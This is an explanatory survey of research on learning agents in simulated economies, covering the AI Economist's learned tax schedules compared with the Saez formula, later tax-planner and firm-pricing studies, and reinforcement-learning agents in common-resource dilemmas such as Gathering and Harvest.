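- $G(z)$ is the average weight that society gives to an extra coin for people who earn more than $z$, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1. It is low if society cares mainly about the poor.
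- $a(z) = z f(z) / (1 - F(z))$ compares the number of people earning about $z$ with the number earning more. Here $f$ is the density of incomes, and $F(z)$ is the share of people who earn no more than $z$.
- $e(z)$ is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which a person's income rises when the share of each extra coin they keep rises by 1 per cent.

The formula balances the gain from redistributing extra tax against the loss from people working less. Suppose the government slightly raises the rate on coins earned just around $z$. Everyone who earns more than $z$ pays a little extra. Society gains 1 for each coin redistributed and loses $G(z)$ for taking it from these people, so the gain is proportional to $(1 - G)(1 - F)$. But people who earn about $z$ now work less, and the government loses tax on the income they no longer earn. That loss is proportional to $\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\, e\,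 z f$. Setting the gain equal to the loss and solving for $\tau$ gives the formula. For example, with $G = 0.4$, $a = 2$ and $e = 0.3$, the best rate is $0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6)$, or 50 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues checked that the planner could find the known answer in a simple economy before using it in a complicated one. Each of 100 workers chooses once how many hours to work, at an hourly wage between 1.24 and 159.1 coins. Utility is income after tax minus $0.0005 \times \text{hours}^{3.5}$. A worker's best choice of hours is proportional to the share of pay they keep, raised to the power 0.4, so everyone has an elasticity of 0.4. No worker's choice affects what another can earn, so this economy meets the formula's assumptions.

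Across five training runs, the planner's schedule closely matched the one from the formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. Having no tax and using a schedule modelled on the US federal income tax both led to considerably worse results. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned economic policies, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe this as the AI Economist recreating a well-known theory. More precisely, it found the rates that the theory recommends for one economy, but not the reasoning that would carry over to another.

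### Gatherers and builders

Gather-Trade-Build violates the formula's assumptions because workers trade and earn income over ten years. Either four workers share a map of 25 by 25 squares, or ten share one of 40 by 40. Wood and stone appear at fixed places and slowly grow back after a worker collects them. Building a house uses one unit of each, and more skilled builders earn more per house. Finished houses block other workers' paths. Moving or gathering takes 0.21 units of labour, placing a market order takes 0.05, and building takes 2.1.

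In the main layout, water divides the map into quarters with passages between them. One quarter has wood, one has stone, one has both, and one has neither. Another layout cuts the map into two halves that workers cannot move between, with wood only in the top half.

In their 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues describe a typical episode without taxes, in which the four workers could earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. The two least skilled workers never built and earned their income by selling wood and stone. The most skilled worker bought materials and built houses almost full time. The other worker built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling materials.

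This division of labour is profitable for both buyer and seller. The least skilled worker gets 11.3 coins if it builds with its own wood and stone. If it sells them for 7 coins each, it gets 14 and avoids the labour of building. The most skilled worker can earn 22.2 coins by building with the same materials, which leaves it with 8.2 after paying for them.

The designers did not assign occupations, but they fixed the skills that make one occupation better than another for each worker. In the 2021 version they also chose the starting places. With four workers, the least skilled starts beside the wood, the next beside the stone, and the best builder in the empty quarter, which has no building materials but is within reach of a market that covers the whole map. The 2020 version assigned starting places at random and produced a similar division of labour, so the chosen starting places are not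 essential to that result, although the researchers named both location and skill as causes.

Learned specialisation is a more modest result here than in Fruit Market, where some farmers became merchants while others with the same role and surroundings did not. Here the workers share a network that learns what a worker with a given skill should do, so no worker has to find its own occupation. Johanson and colleagues add that if the workers trained separately, the first to try trading would have a harder time than those who started once others were already trading.

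### Shifting income between years

The best-paid workers also learned to earn a lot in some years and little in others, which can reduce their tax. Suppose the rates are 20 per cent on the first 50 coins, 60 per cent on the next 50 and nothing above 100. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 40 a year (10 on the first 50 coins and 30 on the next 50), or 80 in total. If it instead earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, it pays only 40, because the coins above 100 are untaxed.

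The saving disappears when rates rise steadily with income, for example from 20 per cent on the first 50 coins to 40 per cent on the next 50 and 60 per cent above 100.

| Rates in the three brackets | Tax on 100 coins in each year | Tax on 0 coins, then 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 0% | 80 | 40 |
| 20%, 40%, 60% | 60 | 90 |

Under rising rates, each coin that a worker moves from a poorer year to a richer one faces the same rate as before or a higher one. For any two incomes $x$ and $y$, the tax $T$ then satisfies

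$$2\,T\!\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right) \le T(x) + T(y),$$

so earning the average in both years never costs more than earning unequal amounts. The two sides are equal if both incomes fall in the same bracket, where shifting income makes no difference.

The workers' behaviour fits this arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues compared the tax workers paid with the tax on the same total income spread evenly over the ten years. Workers saved tax by varying their income from year to year under the learned schedule and the Saez formula, which both had lower rates on some high incomes than on middling ones. They did not do so under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. The 2022 version calls this strategy tax gaming rather than tax evasion, because it is legal within the game and workers cannot hide income.

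The utility function makes this kind of avoidance unusually easy. It depends on accumulated coins and accumulated labour, so a worker loses almost nothing by going a year without income or by doing two years' work in one. This would be harder for people, who have rent to pay every month and get tired. The simulation shows that learning agents can find a gap in a tax schedule when they lose almost nothing by using it. That is useful for testing a schedule, but it doesn't estimate how many people would do the same.

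### How much the learned taxes helped

In the layout with four quarters, the learned planner beat the Saez formula on both definitions of welfare.

| Number of workers | Gain in weighted utility | Gain in equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

These figures come from ten training runs per condition. The advantage was smaller with ten workers, and it almost disappeared for weighted utility. The percentages in the two columns are also not directly comparable. The 12 per cent gain in the product reflects changes in coins and equality, but the 8 per cent depends on where zero utility is set, which is arbitrary. Adding a constant to everyone's utility would change that percentage without changing anything in the economy.

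The planner also had the best average score in the four versions of the divided map. Its lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant in the version that put the two workers of middling skill in the half with wood, but every other comparison was significant. The US rates were a fixed copy of the real tax schedule and had not been adjusted to this economy. They often did better than the Saez formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers, so the planner's lead over the formula may overstate its lead over the best simple alternative.

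The learned tax schedule looks odd because its rates go up and down as income rises, while the US rates rise and the Saez rates in this economy mostly fall. With four workers, the highest learned rates apply to income between about 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest apply to the brackets just below and above, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. In the 2020 version, the planner also set a higher rate on income above 510 coins than the rate under either the Saez formula or the US schedule.

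Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of these rates, but one of their measurements partly explains them. Only the best builder earned enough to pay the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins. When this rate was higher, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less. A low rate in that bracket therefore helps the gatherers by leading the builder to buy more from them. Under the learned taxes, the gatherers earned 9 per cent more from trade than under the alternatives, and the transfer of wealth from the best builder to the others was 46 per cent larger.

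The same mechanism worked in reverse in the 2020 version. Under the Saez taxes, the best builder gathered more of its own materials and bought less, while the low-skilled workers gathered less. The economy lost some of its division of labour, and with it one of the ways the builder's income reached everyone else.

Separate training runs produced similar tax schedules for the same economy, but the best schedule changed with the economy. On the divided map, when the planner maximised equality times productivity and the two best builders had access to wood, it set lower tax rates on income between 204 and 510 coins than on income below 84 coins. When those builders had no access to wood, it set higher rates on the upper range. The researchers treat this as evidence that the method adapts. It also means that a schedule learned in one simulated economy is a poor guide to tax in another, even if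 the two differ only in which agents have access to wood.

### Was the Saez formula a fair baseline?

The formula needs an elasticity, and the researchers obtained two very different values. To measure it, they trained workers under a range of flat taxes and fitted a line to the results:

$$\log Z = e \log(1 - \tau) + \text{constant},$$

where $Z$ is the workers' total income and $\tau$ is the single rate on all of it. The slope gave an elasticity of about 0.87. They then tried many values in the formula itself, trained workers under the taxes that each one produced, and found that welfare was highest with a value of about 3.

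With $G = 0.4$ and $a = 2$ as before, the formula gives a tax rate of 26 per cent if the elasticity is 0.87 but only 9 per cent if it is 3.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to interactions between workers. Saez's analysis assumes that when one person works less, nobody else's income changes. In Gather-Trade-Build, a tax on the builder also hurts the gatherers, whose welfare counts most. The regression doesn't capture this harm because a fall in the price of wood moves coins from seller to buyer without changing total income. A higher elasticity lowers the recommended rates, which partly compensates for the missing effect.

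Income shifting may widen the gap further. Under a flat tax, a worker saves nothing by moving income between years, so the regression can't capture this response. Under the formula's falling rates, shifting saves tax, which makes taxable income more sensitive to the schedule than the regression estimate implies. Either way, 3 is the value at which the formula works best in this economy, and it should not be taken as a measurement of how strongly workers respond to tax.

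This treatment favoured the formula in one respect. The researchers chose the best elasticity separately for each economy and each definition of welfare by trying out the taxes and observing the results, which no real tax authority could do. The 2020 version used elasticities estimated by regression and reported a larger gain of 16 per cent in equality times productivity. The later version's figure of 12 per cent is the better guide, although other details of training also changed between the two.

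The comparison was uneven in other respects. The formula applies to an economy with a single decision and no trade, and it does not maximise equality times productivity. Tuning it meant adjusting one number, while the planner could adjust seven rates every year and had trained for a billion steps in the same simulation. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the formula's assumptions lead to worse results when workers trade and plan ahead. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is needed to do better. Searching for the best fixed set of seven rates in the same simulation would test that, but this was not among the four kinds of tax that the 2021 version compared.

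### An experiment with people

The 2020 version includes a test with human participants, recruited in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Groups of four played five-minute episodes of the house-building game under each of four tax systems, in random order. Each participant earned 5 dollars plus a bonus based on their utility in the game, for an average of 11.26 dollars in about half an hour.

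The researchers used one fixed schedule from the simulations instead of the planner itself, and named it "Camelback" for its shape. Like the schedule from the later version, it had high rates between 39 and 160 coins. Because people built fewer houses than the trained agents did, the researchers divided all the income boundaries by three so that the higher brackets still applied to someone.

They also turned off trading because none of the trading interfaces they tried was usable enough. This removed the part of the economy that the learned taxes supposedly handle better than the formula, because without a market, a tax on the best builder cannot reduce what gatherers earn from selling wood. The interface also showed participants how many more houses they could profitably build that year, which made them respond to tax more like the calculating agents in the simulation.

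Two batches of the experiment gave somewhat different results. In the first, with 58 participants, Camelback did significantly better than no taxes on equality times productivity, but was only comparable with the Saez and US schedules. In the second, it did significantly better than all three on welfare weighted towards the poorest participants. The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 episodes because total income was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of lost connections or idle players. That is a reasonable suspicion, but taxes also affect income, so excluding episodes only for technical faults would have been safer.

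People also blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and some trapped other players in corners, which the agents had not learned to do. The researchers suggest that the lack of trade was partly responsible, since a player who cannot buy from or sell to the others has less reason to let them prosper. They still found the results encouraging, but explicitly declined to recommend the schedule for a real economy. The 2021 version reports only simulations.

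### Claims and criticism

Salesforce presented the project more boldly than the papers do. Marginal Revolution's *A Real World AI Economist?* (2020) quotes Salesforce's announcement that the system can "objectively automate policy design and evaluation". Another Salesforce post contrasts the work of Zheng and colleagues with traditional economics and describes AI as representing the world more realistically.

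The word "objectively" leaves out that someone has to choose whether the planner maximises weighted utility or equality times productivity. With ten workers, the planner learned different taxes for each objective. In his survey for economists, Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare function, and because workers can respond to tax only through the actions the designers gave them. They cannot emigrate, hide income or vote the planner out.

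Gather-Trade-Build is more realistic in a narrow sense, because it includes trade and income over several years, which the Saez model leaves out. But its workers are four or ten copies of one network, and the designers only roughly adjusted their skills and labour costs to make incomes resemble the US distribution. In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues say that the simulation lacks grounding in real-world data and that its conclusions do not apply to real economies.

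Zheng and colleagues also claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's objection that patterns in past data may no longer hold when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. Their reason is that the workers adapt to every new tax. This is true of the simulated workers, but a forecast for a real country would also require them to adapt as people do. They may not, as the behaviour of the players who trapped each other in corners suggests. Tacchetti and colleagues, whose review shares an author, David Parkes, with the AI Economist papers, accept that simulations can provide evidence about untried policies, but add that the validity of this evidence is always limited by how plausible the model is and how reliably it fits the data.

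Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* identifies a more immediate use for learning agents. Existing simulations of the US tax system cover thousands of details of the law but have a limited ability to predict how people will react to a change. Learning agents might help fill that gap, and some later planners have moved in this direction by using simulated households based on economic data. For that purpose, the income shifting in Gather-Trade-Build may be more useful than the learned tax rates. It exposed a weakness in a tax schedule before the schedule applied to real people, and an official can check the arithmetic without trusting the simulation.

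## Do learned taxes and economic strategies appear in other simulated economies?

Since the AI Economist, researchers have trained tax planners in other simulated economies and added learning firms and households to existing economic models. None of the three main follow-up studies on policy reproduces the AI Economist's advantage over the Saez formula or its tax schedule, which had the highest rates on middle incomes. The findings on firms are more consistent, but two of the main studies share several authors and use a similar model.

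### A planner that cannot see the economy

The AI Economist's planner observes the economy before it sets each year's tax rates. To test whether it uses this information, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (*Large Legislative Models*, 2024) retrained it in Gather-Trade-Build with all its observations replaced by a fixed list of ones. Over three training runs, it performed as well as the original, even though it could no longer react to what the workers did.

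In the original study, Zheng and colleagues did not compare their planner with the best fixed set of rates. If the planner gains nothing from observing the economy, a fixed schedule would probably do as well, and a simpler search might find it. Gasztowtt and colleagues tried simpler searches in three small games in which selfish agents do badly as a group, but not in Gather-Trade-Build. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left, and the policymaker sets three tax rates that depend on how many apples an agent has picked recently. In Clean Up, apples grow faster when agents leave the orchard to clean a river, and the policymaker adds a reward to harvesting, to cleaning and to all other actions.

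One of the simpler methods was an epsilon-greedy bandit, which tracks the average payoff from each combination of rates, usually picks the best so far, and occasionally tries another at random. The researchers' own method was to give a language model a description of the game and a record of earlier policies and their results, and ask it for the next policy. The table's figures are averages over ten runs and include only the steps spent evaluating policies, not the agents' training after each change.

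| Policymaker | Harvest payoff | Harvest steps | Clean Up payoff | Clean Up steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | 44.7 | 984,000 | 43.9 | 2,465,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy bandit | 44.0 | 587,000 | 38.2 | 2,003,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 | 36,000 | 35.6 | 90,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 | 51,000 | 39.2 | 89,000 |

In Harvest, the AI Economist did about as well as the bandit but took longer. In Clean Up it was clearly the best, because it chooses each of the three rewards separately. The reward for "all other actions" has to be close to zero or the agents stop doing anything useful. The AI Economist could learn this once, while the bandit had to relearn it for every combination of rewards. The AI Economist also raised the reward for cleaning to about 2.75, whereas Gemini stopped at about 2.0 and tended to avoid extreme values. The learned planner's advantage in some games therefore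 comes from efficient search.

The language models needed far fewer trials, partly because they could use what they had learned before the experiment. They did worse in all three games when the researchers withheld the description and asked them only to maximise an unnamed function.

### Taxing households that save

Workers in Gather-Trade-Build earn no interest on their coins. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, built a simulator in which they do, using the Bewley-Aiyagari model, a standard model of households that save because their future earnings are uncertain. Each household chooses how many hours $h$ to work and what share of its resources to save. It gets reward from consumption $c$ and loses some for work:

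$$\frac{c^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta} - \frac{h^{1+\gamma}}{1+\gamma}.$$

The government chooses how much to spend, and sets two numbers for its income tax and two for its wealth tax. The tax on an income $i$ is

$$T(i) = i - (1-\tau)\frac{i^{1-\xi}}{1-\xi},$$

which makes the marginal rate $1 - (1-\tau)\,i^{-\xi}$. The number $\tau$ sets the general level of tax, and $\xi$ sets how steeply rates change with income. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $\xi = 0.1$, for example, the marginal rate is 20 per cent at an income of 1 and about 36 per cent at an income of 10. Rates can rise steadily or fall steadily, but they can't go up and down, so no government in TaxAI could have learned the AI Economist's schedule. The same is true of a business-cycle economy that Curry and colleagues built in 2022. Mi and colleagues list it as one of TaxAI's two closest predecessors, with up to 100 households that save, but its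 income tax was linear.

Mi and colleagues compared seven multi-agent learning algorithms against an untaxed economy and a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate policies by selecting and recombining the best. They did not include the Saez formula. These are some of their results for 100 households and a government that maximises social welfare.

| Method | Years the economy lasted | Social welfare | GDP per head | Wealth Gini (0 = equal) |
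|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 1 | 2.9 | 4.3 million | 0.79 |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 6.9 | 12 million | 0.54 |
| Independent PPO | 163 | 1,036 | 8.4 million | 0.62 |
| MAPPO | 275 | 3,335 | 7.3 million | 0.61 |
| HATRPO | 300 | 1,945 | 17 million | 0.52 |
| BMFAC | 293 | 3,722 | 2.8 million | 0.48 |

Independent PPO is the closest method in this comparison to the AI Economist, and Mi and colleagues cite the AI Economist paper for it. It produced the lowest welfare of the seven learning algorithms. The untaxed economy lasted only a year, so its score is hard to compare with those of economies that lasted up to 300 years.

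The ranking of the algorithms depends heavily on which outcome one values. BMFAC, which simplifies the problem by treating households as a crowd, came first on welfare but produced only about a sixth of HATRPO's GDP per head. HATRPO did best when the government's objective was changed to GDP, and BMFAC did best when it was changed to equality. When MADDPG, another algorithm, was used to maximise GDP, the poorest half of households supplied about twice as much labour as the richest tenth but consumed less than one per cent as much.

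The best method also depends on the number of households. With ten households and GDP as the objective, the genetic algorithm achieved 170 million per head, about five times as much as the best learning algorithm. With 100 it was slightly behind, and with 1,000 or more it produced no result. Learning seems to be most useful here when the economy is too large for the genetic algorithm.

Mi and colleagues also found that households trained with MADDPG paid less tax and had higher utility than households following random or genetic-algorithm policies. They call this "tax evasion behavior", but households in TaxAI cannot hide income. The MADDPG households worked and consumed less, which is an ordinary response to taxes on income and spending. This is weaker evidence of strategic avoidance than the income shifting in Gather-Trade-Build.

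### Workers and a planner made from language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the workers and the planner with copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 100 workers has a skill level drawn from a distribution that matches US census data, and a written persona, such as a teacher or an entrepreneur. Each worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. At the start of each tax year, the planner can raise or lower the rate in each of seven tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points. The models' weights never change. Instead, the models are meant to improve by using the past choices and results that the program adds to their prompts.

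As in the AI Economist, the workers need time to adjust before the planner changes the rates again. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare with tax years of 8 steps, and 90 per cent with tax years of 128 steps. When the prompt no longer told the planner to settle on the best rates it had found, its score in a shorter test fell from 85 to 63 per cent.

In the main experiment by Karten and colleagues, workers' utility fell when they were dissatisfied with the tax system. Welfare was the sum of utilities weighted by the inverse of income, much like one of the two definitions that Zheng and colleagues used. Compared with the US federal schedule, the planner's rates raised welfare by 93 per cent, and the schedule that Karten and colleagues call Saez raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez schedule also outperformed the planner in a second experiment with three brackets and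 a conventional utility function, although the paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez.

These results don't show that the formula is better than a learned planner either. In the main experiment, the "Saez" schedule came from a search that started at the planner's rates, tried small changes and kept the best. Except by chance, such a search can't end up with worse rates than it started with. The schedule's lead over the planner shows that better rates existed close to the planner's. In the three-bracket experiment, the researchers did apply the formula, but they again started from the planner's solution.

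The planner's schedule also differed from the AI Economist's. It flattened the rates in the first four brackets and cut the top rate by five points, while the "Saez" search raised the rate on incomes between 192,000 and 244,000 dollars.

### Firms that learn to set prices

Economists have long simulated economies in which every firm follows a fixed rule. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) let some of the consumer-goods firms in one such economy learn instead. The economy had 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 makers of consumer goods. A firm following the fixed rule raises its price if it has sold out and charges less than average. It cuts its price if it has unsold goods and charges the average or more. Otherwise, it adjusts how much it produces.

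The researchers replaced between 1 and 20 of these firms with Q-learning agents, which store their value estimates in a table. A learning firm observes how its price compares with the average and how its output compared with demand, then chooses a price and a production target. Its reward is its profit, or −100 if it goes bankrupt.

Consumers visit a few firms at random and buy from the cheapest first. The number they visit determines how competitive the market is. Three strategies appeared.

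| Strategy | Conditions | Price | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | One learning firm; consumers visit two firms | Far above average | Very low |
| Dumping | One or two learning firms; consumers visit five | Slightly below rivals | High |
| "Perfect competition" | Three or more learning firms with a shared table; consumers visit five | Close to average | Moderate |

A firm can charge almost anything when consumers compare only two firms, because they often have to buy from the expensive one as well. If consumers compare five, a learning firm does better by pricing just below its rivals and taking their customers, but this stops working when several learning firms try it at once. Brusatin and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term "perfect competition" loosely. Economists use it for a market where no firm can influence the price.

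The third strategy also depends on how the firms were trained. Firms that share a table must act alike in the same situation, so they can't divide the market. When each firm had its own table, three learning firms could all keep dumping. With 20 learning firms, some undercut the market, some charged very high prices and the rest stayed near the average. Their total profits were higher than with a shared table, although they could not communicate. Separate learners had also found different ways to make a living in Fruit Market.

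Total output was higher with any number of learning firms than with none. Dumping made output less stable because it bankrupted more of the rule-following firms, while "perfect competition" made output more stable. *Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning* (Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues, 2026) found the same three strategies and the same division into groups when firms learned separately. But neither output nor volatility rose or fell steadily as the share of learning firms grew. The paper shares three authors with the 2024 study, so it is a useful extension but not an independent replication.

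Most firms in both studies still followed fixed rules, so dumping may have worked only because competitors were slow to respond. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) gives some reason to think it can also work against firms that adapt. The paper applied deep reinforcement learning to economist Reinhard Selten's 1965 model of competition between a few firms. Predatory pricing, which means charging so little that rivals leave the market, appeared in equilibrium when some firms had higher costs than others.

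Learning sellers also respond to local conditions. *Adaptive Agents in Spatial Double-Auction Markets* (Mastio, Saves and colleagues, 2026) simulates 40 firms, some of which produce a waste material that others can use. Sellers learn which of 30 price levels to charge, and add the cost of transport. Buyers do not learn, and take the best offer if it is cheap enough compared with a fixed outside price of 100. Sellers pay a disposal fee for whatever they can't sell, so if the fee is 50, a seller loses less by paying a buyer 40 to take a unit than by sending it to landfill. When buyers wanted twice as much as sellers had, prices settled near 100. When buyers wanted only half of what sellers had, higher disposal fees lowered prices, which fell below zero where firms were close together.

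Mastio and colleagues then ran 20,000 simulations to see what determines how much waste the firms exchange. The density of firms by itself explained 63 per cent of the variation, transport costs 17 per cent, and the disposal fee only 2 per cent. The fee mattered more where firms were far apart. The researchers suggest using the fee and cheaper transport as policy tools because a government can't easily change where firms are.

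### Checking against a known equilibrium

Agents' policies can stop changing because the agents have found good ones, or because they stopped exploring too early. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If researchers can work out an equilibrium by other means, they can check whether learning leads to it, as Zheng and colleagues did in their one-decision economy.

The most thorough check of this kind comes from Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used real business cycle models, in which households decide how much to consume, save and work while random shocks make the economy more or less productive. In the simplest case there is one household, and its capital wears out completely every period. Output $Y_t$ depends on capital $K_t$, labour and the current shock. At the best policy, consuming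 one more unit now is worth as much as investing it:

$$\frac{1}{c_t} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{c_{t+1}}\cdot \alpha\,\frac{Y_{t+1}}{K_{t+1}}\right].$$

Utility is the logarithm of consumption, so $1/c$ is the value of one more unit consumed. The discount factor is $\beta$, and $\alpha Y/K$ is what one more unit of capital adds to output. Suppose the household always consumes a share $s$ of output and invests the rest, so that $c_t = sY_t$ and $K_{t+1} = (1-s)Y_t$. Substituting these into the equation cancels everything except

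$$s = 1 - \alpha\beta.$$

With the study's values of $\alpha = 0.36$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the household should consume 65.8 per cent of output whatever the shock. The learning household started without knowing this formula and came close to that share after about 10,000 steps.

When capital lasts longer, no exact formula exists, so the researchers compared the household's choices with a numerical solution from Dynare, a program that economists commonly use. The choices were similar, and consumption followed the same path after a sudden rise in productivity. The researchers then trained 20 identical households that could become unemployed and compared them with a well-known model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith. In that model, economists assume that next period's total capital is a linear function of this period's. The learning households produced an almost perfectly linear relationship without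 that assumption. Wealth inequality matched less closely, with a Gini coefficient of 0.18 in the training run that Gabriele and colleagues present, compared with 0.25 in the original model.

These checks show that the algorithms can solve some standard economic problems. They are possible only where another method already works, and Rawat finds that exact methods generally match or beat reinforcement learning in such cases. The reason to use reinforcement learning is to study larger models that have no known solution. Gabriele and colleagues then studied one such model, in which households earned different returns on their savings. Households whose capital earned nothing learned to spend almost everything they had, a behaviour that economists often write into their models as a rule. The Gini coefficient rose to 0.61, but there was no known answer to compare it with.

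Researchers can still test a learned outcome in such a model by checking whether an agent could have earned more by acting differently. Mastio and colleagues did this for their waste sellers by calculating, at each step, what a seller would have earned at every other price if its competitors had kept theirs. If a seller earned 900 and could have earned 950 at the best price, its regret was 50. Total regret fell towards zero in both market conditions they tested, so the sellers had come close to an equilibrium. But the test covered only the 30 available prices and one step at a time, and the buyers could not respond with new strategies.

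*Algorithmic Predation* used both approaches. Selten's model has an exact solution as long as no firm can drop out, but the versions that can lead to predatory pricing don't. The equilibria in those versions had to pass a separate check.

The other studies have less evidence about whether their agents' strategies are optimal or near an equilibrium. Brusatin and colleagues consider their economy far too large to solve, so better strategies may exist than the three profitable ones their firms found. *TaxAI* compares nine algorithms with one another, and even the best may be far from an equilibrium. The "Saez" search in *LLM Economist* looked for better tax rates near the planner's own, which partly tests the planner but not whether each worker was choosing its best hours.

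### What the agents are able to do

The main objection to all these studies, which Rawat raised about the AI Economist, is that agents can respond only in ways the simulator allows. For example, a learning firm in the model by Brusatin and colleagues can't buy a competitor. If no agent avoids a tax, the tax may be well designed, or the designers may have left out the action that people would use to avoid it. Finding an exact equilibrium of the simulated economy doesn't reduce this problem.

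Modellers reply that earlier simulations were more restrictive because their designers had to specify how each agent would behave, which left the simulations open to the Lucas critique. *ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents adaptive agents as a way to address this critique. Gabriele and colleagues similarly argue that learning removes the need to search for a realistic behavioural rule, because behaviour follows from maximising a reward. The firms in the 2024 study learned to undercut their rivals when consumers compare more prices, without being programmed to do so.

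That is a good answer to the complaint about fixed rules, but the designers still decide what the agents want, what they observe and what they can do, and each of these can determine the result. The language-model workers are an extreme case because their instructions include some of their attitudes to tax. One persona describes an entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". Karten and colleagues report that entrepreneurs become dissatisfied with tax at long working hours, but this finding partly reflects the persona they wrote.

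In the version of the same study without elections, workers could respond to tax rates only by changing their hours. In another version, they could also vote each year to replace the planner with another candidate. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and set taxes that suited them, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the new leader's taxes.

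## Do learning agents preserve a shared resource or exhaust it?

In Harvest and Clean Up, Gasztowtt and colleagues used a policymaker to stop selfish agents from doing badly as a group. Earlier researchers had tested selfish agents in versions of these games without a policymaker. In one well-known experiment, the agents stripped a shared orchard bare, then restored its yield by attacking each other. Later researchers found more peaceful remedies, but most involved training designed to include concern for others or a way to enforce agreements.

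### Greed and fear

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs here come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Each cell gives the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
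| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. A game is a social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and if players have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed or fear. Greed means $T > R$, so a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Fear means $P > S$, so a player that expects defection does better to defect too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, for example when $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $T = 4$ and $S = 0$. The Stag Hunt has only fear, because two players do best by hunting a stag together, but one that tries it alone gets nothing and would have done better hunting a hare.

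Restraint in a fishery takes many decisions over a season, and people also have to learn how to fish, but a payoff table treats cooperation as a single choice. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game in which some policies count as cooperating and others as defecting, and their total rewards satisfy the same inequalities that define a social dilemma in a payoff table. They filled in the table by training agents under different conditions, sorting them into cooperators and defectors by their behaviour, and having them play each other.

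### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the game Gathering, two agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and each apple reappears after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam that removes the other agent for a set time after two hits. Removing the other agent earns no points but leaves all the apples to the attacker. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were slow to return or removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful and removals were short.

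In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, each wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. Agents hunted together more often when this distance or the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some pairs met before hunting. In other cases, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity helps agents learn whichever skill is harder. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, which an agent can do while almost ignoring the other agent. In Wolfpack, the harder skill is coordinating with a partner.

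Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, an attack takes time now and benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. Giving more weight to future rewards no longer increased defection when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them. The agents used deep Q-networks (DQN), a form of Q-learning that trains a neural network on a store of past experience. A larger store made them defect less in both games, and in Gathering this may be because it gave them more practice at dodging the beam.

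### An orchard that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back, so agents can fight over them but can't use them up. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples remain nearby. Its commons game, now usually called Harvest, puts 12 independent DQN agents in an orchard for 1,000 steps.

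| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth at each step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent that takes the last apple in an area gains 1 point but stops apples from growing back there for the rest of the episode. An agent alone on a small map learned to avoid this and came close to the best possible harvest. In a group, an agent that leaves an apple may lose it to another agent.

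A fall in the harvest can come from clumsy picking, fighting or a lack of fruit, and the agents' rewards don't show which. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four measures for the whole group, each averaged over episodes. In these measures, $R^i$ is the total reward of agent $i$, $N$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the number of steps.

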